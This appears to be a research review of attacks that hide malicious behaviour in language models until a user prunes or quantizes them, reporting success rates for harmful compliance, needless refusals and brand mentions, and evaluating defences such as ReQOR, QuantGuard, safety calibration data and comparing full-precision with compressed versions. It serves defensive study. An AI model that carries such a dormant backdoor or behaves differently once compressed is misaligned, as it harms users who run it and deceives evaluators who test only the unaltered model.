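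Users also decide how much to prune. The team tested removing 20% or 50% of the weights. They also tested a pattern called 2:4, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero and lets the model run faster on some hardware. They left out magnitude pruning at 50% because it badly damages even ordinary models. The attacker in this scenario does not know which method, amount or calibration text a user will choose.

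The experiments covered five models with about seven to nine billion weights each. The hidden behaviours were needless refusals, brand mentions and compliance with harmful requests. To test compliance, the researchers sent each model 300 harmful requests and had another language model rate the answers on a five-point scale, counting a 4 or a 5 as compliance. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred, in per cent, as a range across the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models that the paper covers in most detail.

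| Behaviour | Attacked, unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 2.0–9.3 | 92.3–95.7 | 80.7–93.0 | 36.0–89.3 | 19.3–70.7 |
| Needless refusals | 0.5–2.1 | 92.7–95.5 | 97.2–98.4 | 67.8–98.7 | 21.4–47.9 |
| Brand mentions | 0.1–0.9 | 61.5–94.3 | 96.6–99.5 | 34.0–62.1 | 4.7–34.7 |

Before pruning, the attacked models looked normal. Their average scores on five general benchmarks fell by at most 2.9 points, and the attacked Llama complied with 2.0% of harmful requests, compared with 7.3% for the original.

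Egashira and colleagues say in their abstract that the attacked models consistently show strong malicious behaviour after any of the three pruning methods. This claim is fair for magnitude pruning and mostly fair for Wanda, but too strong for SparseGPT. After 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, the attacked Llama complied with 19.3% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for an ordinary Llama pruned in the same way, so the attack added almost nothing. SparseGPT still doesn't protect reliably against the attack, since the attacked OLMo model complied with 92.7% of harmful requests when SparseGPT removed only 20% of the weights.

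Pruning can also make a model less safe when nobody has tampered with it. Pruning the original Llama with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern raised its compliance with harmful requests from 7.3% to 29.3%, and the original Qwen model changed by a similar amount. Users therefore have a reason to test a compressed model even if they trust its publisher.

### Partial defences against the pruning attack

The researchers tested defences against the harmful-compliance version of the attack. They first replaced the general calibration text with harmful requests and suitable refusals. With SparseGPT at 50%, this cut compliance from between 36% and 89% to less than 4%, but lowered general benchmark scores by three to four points. It had almost no effect with Wanda, where compliance stayed between 87% and 93%. The researchers suggest that the defence works better with SparseGPT because SparseGPT adjusts the remaining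 weights, which gives the safety examples more influence over the finished model.

In another experiment, the team restored a tenth of the weights that pruning had removed. Compliance fell to 14% or less when they used their knowledge of the attack to choose which weights to restore, but it remained as high as 75% when they used only the information a user would have.

Further training was more successful, at least for the one Qwen model they tried. Training on general examples left the harmful behaviour in place. When half of the examples showed the model refusing harmful requests, compliance fell almost to zero within five training steps. This takes little compute, but the user can only pick the right examples if they know what is wrong with the model.

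Quantizing the pruned model did not remove the problem either. Misbehaviour rates after quantization were 85% to 128% of the rates before it.

Egashira and colleagues published the pruning paper at ICLR in 2026.

### Egashira's papers from 2026

*Widening the Gap*, from May 2026, returned to the quantization methods on which the GGUF attack had only partly worked. Zhan and colleagues report high attack success rates against GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF's i-quants, all of which use calibration data. They tested three kinds of hidden behaviour and used a different technique from the earlier papers. Their result gives GPTQ users much less reason to be reassured by the 2025 experiments.

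When Seo and colleagues tested this attack, the full-precision models never showed the hidden behaviour. After quantization, the average success rate was 68%, but this covers only the eight combinations of model, behaviour and compression method in which the attack worked. It therefore measures how strong a successful attack is and gives little indication of how often an attempt succeeds. Their results also weaken the case for noise, which Egashira and colleagues had called promising in the GGUF paper.

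Zhan is the first author of *Widening the Gap* and Egashira the second, a change from the three earlier papers. The order is the same on *All-in-One*, the October 2026 paper, which also examines pruning. The sources consulted include no record of a talk or public statement by Egashira in 2026, so these papers are the best evidence of what Egashira is working on now.

### How other researchers have responded

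*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) looks for stronger attacks in the threat scenario from Egashira's 2024 paper. Defenders have a harder task, because they usually don't know whether a model has been altered or what it might do. Seo and colleagues point out that several existing defences implicitly rely on this knowledge, because researchers choose the settings by checking how well a known attack still works. These defences include noise, the method in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, and FlipGuard, which changes the weights with the largest rounding errors.

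Their ReQOR method avoids this by using the full-precision model as a guide. An attacker may have altered that model, but it still behaves well, so its calculations show what the compressed model should be doing. But a language model works in many steps, each passing its result to the next. By the middle of the process, the compressed model has collected errors from every earlier step, and simply comparing the two models does not show where each error arose.

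ReQOR therefore compares one step at a time. It runs the compressed model on harmless prompts and records the input to each step. It then gives that same input to the full-precision version of the step and measures how the outputs differ. Across many inputs, some patterns of difference are much stronger than others. ReQOR adds a correction that restores the full-precision result along the strongest patterns and leaves the rest of the compressed calculation unchanged.

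In three test cases, correcting the 32 strongest patterns in each step reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Correcting 32 random patterns instead lowered the rate only from 89% to 85% in the worst case. This is good evidence that the attacks' effects on the model's calculations are concentrated in the strongest patterns, which a defender can find without knowing what the attacker wanted.

The small version of the correction raised average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 gibibytes, compared with 9.74 for the uncompressed models. A larger version stopped more attacks but needed 4.90 gibibytes, losing a good part of the memory saved by compression. Both versions slightly improved average MMLU scores over the undefended compressed models.

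QuantGuard, a competing defence, changes how individual weights are rounded. It did about as well as ReQOR in most tests of the older attacks, but it didn't reduce the 2026 attack's success rate, which stayed at 69%. Even with ReQOR, one of the older attacks caused needless refusals in 11% of the smallest Qwen model's answers. The main tests covered only the three zero-shot methods from the 2024 paper, so they don't show how well ReQOR would protect someone using a k-quant.

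Building the correction also requires the full-precision model, and running it requires software that can apply it alongside the compressed weights. Many GGUF users download a file that someone else has compressed, so they would have to rely on that person to prepare the correction or download the much larger original and do it themselves.

These defences address only behaviour that quantization triggers. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* states that its method does not guarantee protection against hidden behaviour already active in the full-precision model, and it does not consider models that are trained extensively after quantization.

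Dardini and colleagues suggest running the same tests on the full-precision and compressed versions of a model and looking for differences, especially in the details that matter most for security. In all of their experiments, testing the exact compressed model would have exposed the attack. Comparing the two versions also makes a problem easier to recognise, because a sudden change between them is suspicious even without an agreed acceptable score.

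### Model hubs and compression software

The attack has begun to appear in material for security professionals. The security-testing company Promptfoo has a catalogue entry, *Quantization-Based LLM Poisoning*, that lists the 2024 attack and the three quantization methods it affects. The entry relies on the original paper and reports no independent test. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), which is about verifying quantized models as they pass from publisher to user, also cites the 2024 paper.

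The sources found for this report don't describe any hub that routinely checks compressed models for hidden behaviour, or any quantization software that adds noise or applies any of the newer defences as standard. Such checks may exist without public documentation.

Hubs should find GGUF models easier to test than pruned ones. Someone other than the user commonly compresses a GGUF model and uploads the result, so the hub already has the exact file that people will run. It could test that file before anyone downloads it, starting with the most popular ones to limit the work. For pruning, the hub would have to create the compressed versions itself, and users can choose from many methods and settings. In October 2025, Egashira and colleagues called for the community to develop rigorous standards for evaluating the security of pruned models, but none of the sources found describes such standards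 in use.
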